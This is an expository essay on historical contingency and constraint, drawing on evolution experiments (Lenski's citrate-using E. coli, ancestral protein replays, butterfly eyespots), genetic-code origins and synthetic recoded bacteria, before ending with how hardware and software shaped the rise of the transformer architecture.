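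In January 2003, one of the twelve flasks turned unusually cloudy. The researchers assumed that other bacteria had contaminated it, so they discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. The restarted culture turned cloudy again within three weeks. Tests showed that the cells were *E. coli* descended from the original population and were growing on citrate.

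*E. coli* has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but normally uses it only when there is no oxygen. In one cell, an accidental duplication put a copy of this gene next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. The first citrate users appeared shortly before generation 31,500 and grew poorly. Later mutations made extra copies of the new arrangement, and the population then grew several-fold.

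There were two possible reasons why this had taken so long and happened only once. The duplication might have been an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or it might have become possible only after other mutations. In a test reported in 2008, Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If the mutation was merely rare, cells from every period should have had the same small chance of producing it, but if it depended on earlier mutations, later cells should have been more likely to produce it.

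Cells from later generations were more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion descended from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, say that in thousands of replays, using clones from 16 points in the population's history, the trait evolved again only from clones of generation 20,000 or later. It was rare even in those clones, and a news account, *59,000 generations of bacteria, plus freezer*, puts the total at 19 mutants.

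The preparation seems to have involved competition as well as genetics. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) found in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that using citrate would have been slightly beneficial to the original ancestor. But mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading quickly then, and a rare citrate user could not have competed with them. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Blount and colleagues explain that further mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and that by then the rapid improvements on glucose had ended, so a weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve.

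Other microbiologists dispute that the trait needed a special history. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, describe experiments in which their group grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only carbon source and obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. When they repeated Lenski's procedure but moved the cells to fresh medium weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. Their explanation is that cells with extra copies of the transporter gene arise often but are easily lost. These cells have an advantage once the glucose runs out, but a daily transfer ends that period before the cells can benefit much.

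Minnich and Hovde also point to a difference between strains. The transporter brings in citrate by pushing out a smaller molecule, such as succinate, which the cell then needs to recover. Their *E. coli* strain, K-12, can recover it. Lenski's strain, B, has a broken gene that prevents this, so it needs another mutation before it can grow well on citrate. Minnich and Hovde put the odds of a cell acquiring both abilities at about one in 100 trillion, and think all twelve flasks would soon have contained citrate users if Lenski had started with K-12.

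These experiments show that the trait is much easier to reach under other conditions. They do not explain why later clones did better than earlier ones in Blount's replays, since a rare double mutation should have been about as likely in the ancestor. Minnich and Hovde's estimate of the odds also seems too low. At about 500 million cells a day, one population would have produced some 2.5 trillion cells by generation 33,000, a fortieth of the number their estimate requires. If strain B was slow because one of its ancestors had lost a gene, the outcome still depended on history, just an earlier part of it.

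So the citrate trait was contingent under the conditions of Lenski's experiment, but *E. coli* could evolve it under other conditions, and a change as small as a weekly transfer made this easier. Any claim that history has made something unattainable should include how strongly selection was favouring it, and for how long at a time.

### Separating chance from contingency

Two replays may end differently because of luck during the replays or because they started from different points. Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, measured these two causes separately. They define chance as divergence between replays from the same starting point, and contingency as the starting point's effect on which outcomes are likely. Telling them apart requires several replays from each of several starting points.

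The team started with six members of the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control when a cell dies. Two were modern human proteins and four were reconstructed ancestors. Three could bind two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, and the other three could bind only BID. The team put the BID-only proteins under selection to gain NOXA binding and the others under selection to lose it, while requiring all six to keep binding BID. They ran four replays from each starting protein.

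To speed this up, they put each protein's gene into a virus that infects bacteria, and arranged for the virus to produce infectious offspring only if the protein bound the right partner. In the replays that penalised NOXA binding, a protein that bound NOXA caused the virus to make defective offspring. The virus went through about 100 rounds of reproduction in four days.

All 24 replays reached the binding pattern that the team had selected for, but they seldom did so through the same amino acid changes. Of the 100 new amino acids that became reasonably common in at least one replay, 73 appeared in only one. On average, two replays that started from the same protein differed in 78% of the amino acids they had acquired, while two that started from different proteins but were selected for the same binding pattern differed in 92%.

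Xie and colleagues also compared the genetic variation within and between replays. Chance increased it by about 30% and contingency by about 80%. Together they multiplied it by about 2.4, close to the expected 1.3 × 1.8. The effect of contingency grew as the starting proteins became more distantly related, reaching about three times that of chance between the most distant ones, while the effect of chance stayed about the same.

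Epistasis was again the reason. When the team moved mutations that had worked in one protein into another, the second protein failed to gain the intended binding pattern in 11 of 12 cases. The exception involved the two most similar proteins in the study.

None of this prevented the proteins from reaching their targets, so these results show contingency but no limit on function. The team did find a limit when it selected for proteins that bound NOXA but not BID, a combination that never arose in the family's history. The human protein MCL-1, which binds both, evolved this combination readily. Two laboratory-evolved versions of human BCL-2 also bound both at the start, but their populations died out under the same selection. The same two proteins could still evolve to lose NOXA binding when selection favoured that. Proteins with the same binding pattern therefore differed in what they could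 evolve next, because they had acquired that pattern through different histories. The comparison rests on only a few proteins, but it is the clearest case in these experiments of history preventing a new function from evolving.

### Selecting for butterfly eyespots

Single proteins and bacteria do not have bodies that develop from an embryo, so experiments on them can't test much about phenotypic constraints. Butterfly wings are more useful for this. The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has a row of eyespots on its wings, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold ring. All the eyespots develop by the same process and tend to vary together, so a butterfly with one large eyespot usually has other large ones. If this link were a strict constraint, breeders would find it easy to enlarge all the eyespots but hard to enlarge one while shrinking another.

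Patrícia Beldade, Kees Koops and Paul Brakefield tried this in a study published in *Nature* in 2002. They selected butterflies for the sizes of two eyespots on the same wing. In some lines they selected for both spots to be larger or both to be smaller, and in others for one to be larger and the other smaller. All the lines responded, and after about 25 generations the team had butterflies with each of the four combinations. The spots' tendency to vary together had not stopped selection from changing their sizes in opposite directions.

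Selection on colour gave a different result. In 2008 Cerisse Allen, Beldade, Bas Zwaan and Brakefield compared selection on size with selection on the proportions of gold and black. Both traits were strongly linked across eyespots in the starting population, so the existing variation alone would have suggested similar results. Selection easily made two eyespots both more gold or both more black, but when it favoured more gold in one and more black in the other, the two spots did not change independently.

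One explanation is the way eyespots develop. Cells at the centre of each future eyespot release a signal that spreads outwards, and the colour of the surrounding cells depends on how much of it reaches them. An eyespot's size depends largely on the strength of its signal, which can differ from one centre to the next, while its colour depends on how the wing tissue responds to a given amount of signal, and that response is shared across the wing. In related species too, eyespots on the same wing differ a good deal in size but little in colour.

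This result is good evidence of a phenotypic constraint, because the forms did not appear even when researchers selected for them. But the experiments used the genetic variation in one laboratory population and ran for a limited number of generations, so a rare mutation might still separate the colours. The result is not evidence of a frozen accident, because the experiments did not test whether the shared response was contingent or had become entrenched.

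### Convergence as evidence against lasting limits

Unrelated lineages living in similar conditions often evolve similar solutions, which is evidence against the idea that history often puts useful forms out of reach. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports that at least 49 separate animal lineages have evolved organs that detect light. Dolphins, many fish and the extinct marine reptile *Ichthyosaurus* all evolved streamlined bodies, although their ancestors were very different.

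Evolution also repeatedly changes the same genes. Orgogozo notes that 111 genes accounted for 611 of 1,008 catalogued cases in which researchers had linked a gene to an evolved difference in animals, plants or yeasts. This overstates the repetition, because researchers tend to start with genes that earlier studies implicated. But repetition also appears in experiments. In one, 115 populations of *E. coli* adapted to 42.2°C over 2,000 generations, and most of their mutations seemed to affect one of two molecular pathways.

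Convergence can also erase the effects of different histories. In another experiment with Lenski's bacteria, researchers took a clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved its descendants to a different sugar, maltose. At first the clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations most of the difference had gone.

Populations can converge in their traits without converging in their genes. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013) started with 60 lineages of a plant virus that had adapted to various hosts and passed them all through tobacco plants 15 times. At the start, lineages tended to do more damage to hosts they had already lived on. By the end, this pattern had disappeared, and a lineage's earlier performance barely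 predicted its later performance, apart from a weak link on one of the four hosts. Yet 68 of the 94 mutations from the first stage were still present, so the viruses' genes still reflected their history even though it had very little effect on what they could do.

The BCL-2 replays also reached the same functions through different mutations. Counting genetic differences can therefore easily overestimate how much history matters, because a lineage that cannot retrace a particular path may still reach the same result by another.

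History can also delay an outcome without preventing it. Blount describes a study of bryozoans, small colonial animals, in which two improvements to their protective covering could evolve only after certain spines had appeared. The improvements took 22 and 33 million years to appear after the spines, but each then evolved several times independently. The need for spines seems to have affected when the improvements evolved more than whether they did.

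Convergence also has exceptions. On four large Caribbean islands, anole lizards repeatedly evolved similar sets of body types, each suited to a particular part of the habitat. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean had seemingly similar opportunities but evolved a different range of types. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use a beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger. After surveying 51 laboratory studies and comparisons from nature, Blount and colleagues conclude that close relatives usually evolve in similar ways, and that different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have been separated.

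### Epistasis can open paths too

Epistasis made some outcomes hard to reach in the receptor and citrate experiments, but it can also make outcomes easier to reach. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed the part of an ancestral steroid receptor that attaches to DNA. The protein could in principle recognise either of two DNA sequences. An earlier experiment had tested all 160,000 (20^4) combinations of the twenty amino acids at four important sites. Most variants worked on neither sequence, but thousands worked on at least one.

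Metzger and colleagues found that single amino acids explained more than half of the variation. Interactions between pairs accounted for nearly all the rest, and for most of a variant's preference for one DNA sequence over the other. Interactions among three amino acids contributed only about 2%.

A simplified example shows why interactions between pairs of amino acids matter. Suppose a positive score means the protein prefers the first DNA sequence and a negative score means it prefers the second. Two amino acids each add 2, for a total of 4. Replacing one with an amino acid that contributes −1 lowers the total to 1, so the protein still prefers the first sequence, and switching would take another mutation. But if the new amino acid also interacts with its neighbour in a way that subtracts 3, the total becomes −2, and one mutation is enough to switch the protein's preference.

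Metzger and colleagues found that pair interactions greatly increased the number of places where a single mutation could change a protein's preference, and also increased the number of variants that worked at all. Without these interactions, proteins with different preferences would have been further apart, with fewer routes between them.

This is consistent with the ratchet. Bridgham and colleagues studied the route back between two particular proteins, whereas Metzger and colleagues counted routes among all possible combinations at four sites. Epistasis can block one route while opening many others. However, Bridgham and colleagues may have missed detours because they studied one historical route, and Metzger and colleagues left out the rest of the protein, which could contain a restrictive mutation.

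### From proteins and microbes to body plans

Gould was mainly interested in body plans, such as the basic arrangement of a vertebrate or an insect. The experiments on proteins and microbes show how history can block an evolutionary route, but they provide little evidence of how often this has happened to whole animals. Bridgham and colleagues expect ratchets at higher levels of organisation wherever later changes in one gene or developmental process have undermined the conditions that an older form needed. They also expect traits to be easy to reverse if they depend on a single mutation, or on several whose effects add up. Nobody knows how many features of a body plan are of each kind.

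The biggest gap in this evidence is development. Blount and colleagues say that their review passes over most of its effects, partly because much of the evidence comes from single-celled organisms. Bacteria in a flask have no equivalent of the dependence between developmental steps that keeps evolution from removing the notochord. Bodies also have alternatives that a single protein lacks. One gene can take over from another, as the mineralocorticoid receptor shows, or a different organ can do the same work.

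Orgogozo doubts for practical reasons that experiments can close the gap. Large organisms breed slowly, laboratory conditions are much simpler than natural ones, and some changes, such as the merger of cells that produced mitochondria, may take thousands or millions of years. Lenski's bacteria went through 65,000 generations in about thirty years, but an animal that breeds once a year would take 65,000 years. Vertebrates have had a notochord for more than 500 million years. To study changes on that scale, biologists have to compare living and fossil species, whose starting points and surroundings no one controlled.

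## The genetic code: how accidental, how frozen, how rewritable

The genetic code is older than any body plan, and nobody can replay its origin. But biologists can study how accidental the code is by comparing it with hypothetical codes. In recent years they have also tested how firmly it is frozen by building bacteria that live without parts of it.

### Was the table an accident?

In the genetic code, changing a codon's third base often leaves its amino acid the same, and all sixteen codons with U in the middle code for amino acids that avoid water. A one-letter mistake in copying or reading a gene therefore tends to do little harm, a property biologists call error minimisation.

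Researchers measure this by picking a property of amino acids, such as how strongly they avoid water, and calculating how much it changes on average when one base of a codon changes. On a common scale of water avoidance that runs from −4.5 to 4.5, phenylalanine scores 2.8. Of the nine possible single-base changes to its codon UUU, one gives phenylalanine again, and the other eight give leucine (three times), isoleucine, valine, cysteine, serine and tyrosine. Those eight changes shift the score by 1.8 on average, compared with 3.9 for a replacement drawn at random from the other nineteen amino acids.

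Researchers score the code by averaging the effects of errors over the whole table, then compare its score with those of random codes. Koonin puts the chance that a random code does as well as the real one at between one in 10 million and one in 100 million. But there are about 10^84 possible codes, so even at the lower probability, about 10^76 of them would do at least as well. The real code is also only about halfway between an average random code and the best one reachable through small rearrangements.

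These figures rule out the extreme version of Crick's theory, in which pure chance filled the table, but they do not show that natural selection favoured the code for its robustness. If each new amino acid took over codons from a similar one, as Crick supposed, robustness would follow as a side effect. Simulations in *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* (2015) support this. When each new amino acid took codons related to those of a similar one already in the code, the resulting code was more robust than the real one, although nothing in the simulation selected for robustness. Novozhilov and Koonin (2009), in *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes*, examined a simpler kind of table that may have come earlier, with only ten amino acids and codons whose third base made no difference. It too was exceptionally robust, so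 robustness may be older than the complete code.

Nearly all this work compares codes by calculation, but Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026), in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, built ten alternative codes in test tubes. They chose which transfer RNAs to add to a cell-free protein-making mixture, and so assigned alanine, serine or leucine to each of nine spare codons. They then randomly mutated the genes for three proteins whose activity is easy to measure. Calculations predicted that mutations would change amino acid properties more under most of the alternative codes than under the standard one, but the proteins lost function to a similar degree under all of them. The ten codes covered only 18% to 51% of the possible range of predicted change, depending on the property. A difference too small to detect in three proteins could also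 matter across a whole organism over many generations. Even so, the result weakens the case that selection must have shaped the genetic code for robustness.

Two other theories try to explain particular assignments. The stereochemical theory, which Crick doubted, has gained some support from experiments with aptamers, short strands of RNA selected for their ability to bind a given molecule. Strands that bind certain amino acids contain those amino acids' codons, or the matching triplets from transfer RNAs, more often than chance would predict. Koonin finds this unconvincing because the effect is statistically significant for only five amino acids, and the supporting results come from complex amino acids that were probably not available when the code began. *Interplay of Fidelity and Diversity in the Evolution of the Genetic Code* (2025) treats chemical affinity as only an early bias that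 limited which assignments were plausible.

The coevolution theory is based on the fact that cells make some amino acids from others. Ten of the twenty, including glycine and alanine, form in experiments that imitate the chemistry of the early Earth, and they have also been found in meteorites. The other ten probably became available only once living things could make them. According to the theory, each of these later amino acids took over some of the codons of the amino acid it was made from. Koonin thinks the code almost certainly grew from a smaller set of amino acids, but says the theory's specific predictions about which amino acids took over which codons are not well supported.

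Koonin regards these explanations as compatible. Chemical affinity, the order in which amino acids became available and selection against errors may each have influenced the code at a different stage, before freezing preserved the result. He treats the frozen accident as the default theory because it does not require any special affinity between amino acids and codons, or any particular properties of the code. In his view, nearly fifty years of research had neither convincingly refuted it nor explained the codon assignments. The code was probably not a pure accident, but this evidence does not explain why life uses this table rather than one of the enormous number of others that would have been about as robust.

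Koonin favours an explanation that Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld proposed in 2006 for why only one code survived, if different groups of early organisms began with different ones. Early organisms exchanged genes often, and a gene works in a new host only if the host reads it with nearly the same code. In the 2006 simulations, codes grew more diverse when organisms did not exchange genes, but only a few survived when they did. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, a code became more useful as more neighbours used it. So the code may be held in place by the exchange of genes between cells as well as by the proteins inside each cell that depend on it.

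### How codons change their meaning in nature

The genetic code never froze completely. In *Natural and artificial variations of the standard genetic code*, Lukeš, Eliáš and colleagues (2025) count more than 50 natural variants, which differ from the standard code at one to six codons, and describe the code as "frozen with occasional melting". One variant is found in human mitochondria, the cell compartments that release energy from food. They have their own small genome and read four codons differently: UGA means tryptophan instead of stop, AUA means methionine instead of isoleucine, and AGA and AGG mean stop instead of arginine.

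Variants tend to occur where a change would disrupt little, which fits Crick's argument. Koonin notes that most are in mitochondria and similar compartments or in bacteria with very small genomes, and that they typically affect stop codons or rare amino acids. Human mitochondria, for instance, make only 13 proteins from their own genes. The known variants may exaggerate the share that involve stop codons, though, because researchers inferred most of them from DNA sequences alone, and a stop codon in the middle of a gene is easy to notice.

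A codon can change its meaning without killing the organism or altering any existing protein if it first disappears from every gene. In many small genomes, mutation tends to replace G and C with A and T, which can gradually remove a rare codon. The organism can then lose the transfer RNA that reads that codon without harm. If the codon later reappears, a transfer RNA carrying a different amino acid can read it.

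A codon can also have two meanings for a time. The yeast *Ascoidea asiatica* has two transfer RNAs that compete for the codon CUG, one carrying leucine and the other serine. At each position coded by CUG, about half the copies of a protein contain leucine and the rest contain serine. If the yeast lost either transfer RNA, CUG would have a single meaning again, which might not be the original one.

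In some single-celled organisms, a codon's meaning depends on its position in the gene. The parasite *Blastocrithidia* reads all three stop codons as amino acids inside its genes, but UAA still ends the protein when it comes at the end of a gene. Biologists know very little about how the cell distinguishes the two uses of UAA.

Koonin sees no evidence that any of the modern variants of the code benefited the organisms with them, and thinks most spread by chance. He pictures the possible codes as peaks in a fitness landscape, separated by deep valleys. Other codes might work about as well as the standard one, but organisms partway between two codes would be so unfit that lineages rarely switch.

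### Replacing codons with synonyms

Genetic engineers can reassign a codon by first removing it from the genome, as has happened in some small genomes. They replace every copy with a synonym, a different codon for the same amino acid, and can then remove the molecule that reads the original codon.

In 2013 George Church's laboratory at Harvard reported the first bacterium of this kind, an *E. coli* without the stop codon UAG. The project required only 321 replacements but took nine years, according to Dutchen's *Researchers clear major obstacle in genetic engineering of proteins*. The cells took 60% longer to double than their parent strain.

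Codons for amino acids are usually far more common than stop codons, so removing them usually takes more changes. In *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome*, Fredens, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed two of the six serine codons and the stop codon UAG. They replaced UCG with AGC, UCA with AGU and UAG with UAA, which meant changing 18,214 codons and rebuilding the whole four-million-base genome from synthetic DNA. The resulting bacterium, Syn61, uses 61 codons to make nearly the same proteins as the original strain, in nearly the same amounts.

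The team could not test every possible combination of synonymous codons, so it relied on one rule that had already worked on a short stretch of the genome containing 83 of the target codons. It divided the genome into 37 pieces of about 100,000 bases each and, working in seven strains, replaced the natural pieces with synthetic ones. A swap could leave a cell with a mix of natural and synthetic DNA, which helped the team locate faults. After each swap, the team sequenced several colonies and counted how often each target codon had changed. If a codon was unchanged in every colony, the new codon was probably lethal at that position.

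Seven codons caused trouble. One was near the start of an essential gene, and a different serine codon worked there. Five were in *yceQ*, a stretch of DNA that databases list as a gene but that may not produce any protein. It overlaps the control region of an essential neighbouring gene, so the team kept the original codons and added a stop codon near the beginning to prevent the cell from translating it. The seventh was in a similar overlap, and another synonymous codon worked. Syn61 took 1.6 times as long as its parent to double.

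The 2013 strain had about the same penalty with 321 replacements, so the number of changes does not determine the penalty by itself. Earlier DNA editing methods also tended to introduce many unintended mutations, whereas the synthesis of Syn61 introduced only eight.

Replacing a codon with a synonym can be harmful because a codon's spelling also affects how the messenger RNA folds and how quickly the cell translates it. *Synthetic genomes unveil the effects of synonymous recoding* (Nyerges, Chiappino-Pepe and colleagues, 2024) measured such effects in another *E. coli* genome from Church's laboratory, which uses 57 codons and contains 62,007 replacements. The new spellings accidentally created many signals that start the copying of DNA into RNA. Cells then made RNA they normally wouldn't, which disturbed their protein production.

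The laboratory had estimated that a piece of about 50,000 bases would contain roughly one lethal fault and several that slowed growth. It solved this by putting a synthetic piece into a cell and then deleting the natural copy, so the cell had to rely on the new version even if it grew very badly. The team measured the cell's RNA and proteins to find likely faults, edited many of them at once, and let the cells evolve further repairs. By June 2024 every part of the genome worked, but the parts were still in seven separate strains.

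The New York Times (2025) describes a race between this laboratory and Jason Chin's group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which had made Syn61. Chin's group completed its own 57-codon bacterium, Syn57, in 2025. The group removed four of the six serine codons, two of the four alanine codons and UAG (MRC LMB, *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*). This took more than 101,000 replacements, over five times as many as Syn61 required. Where the new codons did not work or slowed growth, the group separated overlapping genes, changed the beginnings of genes or used different synonymous codons. Syn57 is alive but grows several times more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*.

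Recoding is much easier in a smaller genome. The chloroplast of the green alga *Chlamydomonas*, where photosynthesis takes place, has only 70 protein-coding genes. Removing every instance of 13 codons from these genes would take just 2,136 replacements. Mordaka, Clouston and colleagues have done this for several important genes that make up about a fifth of the chloroplast's protein-coding DNA (*Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code*, 2026). Algae with recoded versions of two essential genes grew as well as their parent strain.

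For one of those genes, the team tried three designs. The simplest followed a fixed rule, changed 58 codons and succeeded in every cell line. Optimisation software produced the other two, each with 176 changes, and one of them failed completely. The remaining four-fifths of the coding DNA could still contain faults, and the team has not yet shown that all the changes work together.

### Giving freed codons new meanings

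In all these organisms, the remaining codons keep their standard meanings. For example, UUU still codes for phenylalanine in Syn57. The engineers have freed some codons, but giving a freed codon a new meaning is a further step.

Fredens and colleagues showed why a codon has to be removed from a cell's genes before it is given a new meaning. They gave cells a transfer RNA that inserted an artificial amino acid wherever a gene contained UCG. This was extremely toxic to the parent strain, which has UCG throughout its genes, but harmless to Syn61, which has none. The experiment is close to a direct test of Crick's argument, because the harm depended on whether the cell's proteins relied on the codon's old meaning.

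To make a new meaning permanent, engineers also have to remove the molecules that used to read the codon. Syn61 can survive without the transfer RNA for UCA, which ordinary *E. coli* needs. However, Nyerges and colleagues report that slow growth delayed the removal of all the molecules Syn61 no longer needed until after two more rounds of repairs. The cell then needs a new transfer RNA and an enzyme that attaches the new amino acid only to that transfer RNA.

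Even then, another transfer RNA may read the freed codon. Yale Scientific describes this problem in an *E. coli* strain called Ochre, in which researchers gave new meanings to the stop codons UAG and UGA. The cell's tryptophan transfer RNA reads UGG but can also read UGA, so the team had to redesign it to recognise only UGG.

These new meanings matter because the set of twenty amino acids limits what organisms can make more than any other part of the code. Evolution has loosened this limit only slightly. Some organisms use a 21st amino acid, selenocysteine, or a 22nd, pyrrolysine, and both rely on codons that otherwise mean stop. Engineers have used Syn61 to build polymers from artificial amino acids, and Chin's group hopes to do more with Syn57 because it has more free codons. Ars Technica's *Researchers try to cut the genetic code* (2026) reports that a team from Columbia and Harvard is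 instead trying to eliminate one of the twenty, to test the idea that early life used fewer.

Engineers have so far given new meanings to only a few codons in living cells. Koonin takes the survival of recoded bacteria as a sign that different codes may be about equally fit, but a bacterium with a thoroughly different code would be a much better test. The recoded strains grow slowly, but this is weak evidence against Koonin's view, because the faults that engineers have traced mostly involve overlapping genes, control signals and RNA folding, which have little to do with how good the code is.

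### What selection could not reach

Syn61 was always physically possible, but natural selection had almost no chance of producing it, because none of its 18,214 codon replacements is useful alone and some do harm. The spare codons become available only when the last replacements are in place.

Chance can remove a codon from a small genome, but the odds fall quickly as the number of sites grows. Suppose that mutation keeps a codon out of any given site 99.9% of the time (an invented figure) and that sites are independent. With 10 sites, the codon would be completely absent 99% of the time. With 18,214 sites, the probability is

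0.999^18,214 ≈ 0.000000012,

or about one in 80 million. Competition would make things worse. Syn61's parent doubles 16 times in the time Syn61 takes to double ten times, so an equal mixture of the two would end up at 64 to 1 in the parent's favour.

Engineers could avoid both problems because they knew what result they wanted. They made thousands of replacements that had no immediate use, and they grew weak strains away from stronger competitors. They also worked on different parts of the genome in different strains and combined the results, so one fault did not delay the rest of the work. When a replacement failed, they could find it in the DNA sequence, make an exception there, and keep the general rule elsewhere.

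The researchers could not work out all the dependencies in advance, which is much of the reason the projects took so long. They found the problem in *yceQ*, for example, only when the synthetic DNA failed to replace the natural version. Church's laboratory published its 57-codon design in 2016, and *Streamlining the E. coli Genetic Code* reported that year that synthesis had already begun. Eight years later, the genome was still split across seven strains. Chin's group needed six years to get from 61 codons to 57. Both groups were working on one of the best-understood organisms in biology, with a genome hundreds of times smaller than a human's.

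AGENTEX, a newer method that Church's laboratory published in August 2026, leaves the cell's own code alone and runs a second one beside it. As Dutchen explains, natural transfer RNAs all end in the bases CCA, and ribosomes, which assemble proteins, reject those that do not. The laboratory made transfer RNAs with other endings, such as CGA, along with ribosomes that work only with them. The two systems can then share a mixture without interfering, and the second can use up to 34 amino acids. Nobody has to rewrite a genome, because no existing protein depends on the second code. So far AGENTEX works in test tubes, in fluid extracted from cells, and its developers do not know what else it would need to work well inside a living cell.

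## How language models came to share one architecture

The transformer is far younger than the genetic code, but nobody has repeated the development of AI since 2017 to test whether another design could have become standard. The evidence comes from the history of computing, interviews with researchers, public records of which models were built from which, and the designs that developers publish.

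### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses neural networks as its main example of an idea whose success depended on the available chips and software. By 1989 researchers had most of the ingredients of today's deep networks, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight. Deep networks did not become a widely accepted line of research until about two decades later.

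Hooker attributes most of the delay to chips. CPUs, the standard processors of the time, are good at carrying out varied instructions one after another. A neural network mostly needs one simple operation, matrix multiplication, on an enormous scale, and CPUs spend much of their time moving the numbers to and from memory. Software was also an obstacle, because the main AI languages, LISP and Prolog, were built for handling logical rules. People working on neural networks usually had to write in lower-level languages such as C++.

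Chip makers developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, where drawing a picture means doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. In the 2000s researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Neural networks were impractical for decades, then became the dominant method once suitable hardware existed. This is good evidence of contingency, since nobody designed GPUs with neural networks in mind. Hardware may not explain the whole delay, because deep networks also needed far more training data than anyone had in the 1980s.

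Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are heavily optimised for matrix multiplication. A new chip takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done well on chips made for them, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

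### Why attention suits these chips

Before the transformer, most neural language models were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates at each token. It cannot compute the summary after token 1,000 until it has the one after token 999. A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once, but working through the tokens one by one leaves most of that capacity idle.

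Attention lets a model process all the tokens in a given text in parallel, rather than one after another. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To decide how much one token should draw on another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. If three earlier tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

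With all the queries stacked in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where softmax is the step that converts scores into weights and d is the length of a key. Two matrix multiplications handle every position in the text. In training, the full text is already known, so the chip can work on all the positions together. Only when the model writes new text does it have to go one token at a time.

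The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. If each token is compared with itself and every token before it, 1,000 tokens need about 500,000 comparisons and 10,000 tokens need about 50 million. The model also has to store the keys and values of all the earlier tokens while it generates text.

The transformer's advantage over the recurrent networks of 2017 was real but depended partly on the chips. Since then, engineers have fitted transformers and chips more closely together. They designed FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, around how GPUs read and write their memory. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, welcomes this kind of joint design but warns that chips built mainly for transformers could push other approaches aside before anyone has tested them properly, which would be an example of Arthur's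 mechanism.

### Shared software and the cost of leaving it

Software can also determine which ideas succeed. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 26 language-processing researchers, describes a "software lottery" in the field. One interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Researchers used to write most of their own code, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers. Shared libraries such as PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers ended much of this work, and by one account cut the time new students needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. But the same libraries make any project outside them harder by comparison.

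The team also counted citations in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. In 2021, 46.7% of its papers cited BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that anyone could download and adapt. The original transformer paper came second with 27%. Only one other paper had ever passed 20% in a single year, and it described GloVe, an older way of representing words as numbers.

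These figures measure how much of the field was discussing one model. As Gururaja and colleagues point out, this is different from how many papers used it. The figures also don't measure how hard it would have been to use something else. The interviews included only people who had published repeatedly in the field, so they missed people like the colleagues from linguistics whom one interviewee described, who had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning.

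*Should attention be all we need?* describes an obstacle to rival methods that is harder to see than software. Researchers have built up skills and intuitions about how to make neural networks work. A rival method starts without these, so its first results will probably be poor even if it has more potential. The paper's best evidence comes from image recognition, where transformers overtook an older design, the convolutional network. Some of the improvement came from engineering ideas that would work in many kinds of network. When researchers added some of these ideas to an older convolutional design, it became competitive with transformers again on large collections of images.

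Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can widen a gap between designs. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that good scores attract money and researchers to a design, which then scores even better. They say that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which reason explicitly with probabilities, would do with the same investment. This is a fair point, but it is not evidence that Bayesian models would do better.

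Software has also proved easier to replace or extend than these arguments suggest. Gururaja and colleagues' own counts show one library after another rising and falling, although each new leader took a larger share than the last. Similarly, llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, began with Meta's LLaMA. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), it grew to support many architectures as Chinese laboratories released one distinct model after another. Somebody has to add support for each architecture, and some contributors work on the project specifically to support IBM's Granite models. A small research group with an unusual design may not be able to pay for this work.

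### What a new model inherits

Pretraining a large model is so expensive that most people begin with someone else's weights. They may fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower data, add an adapter (a small set of extra weights), or merge several models by combining their weights. They may also quantise it, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

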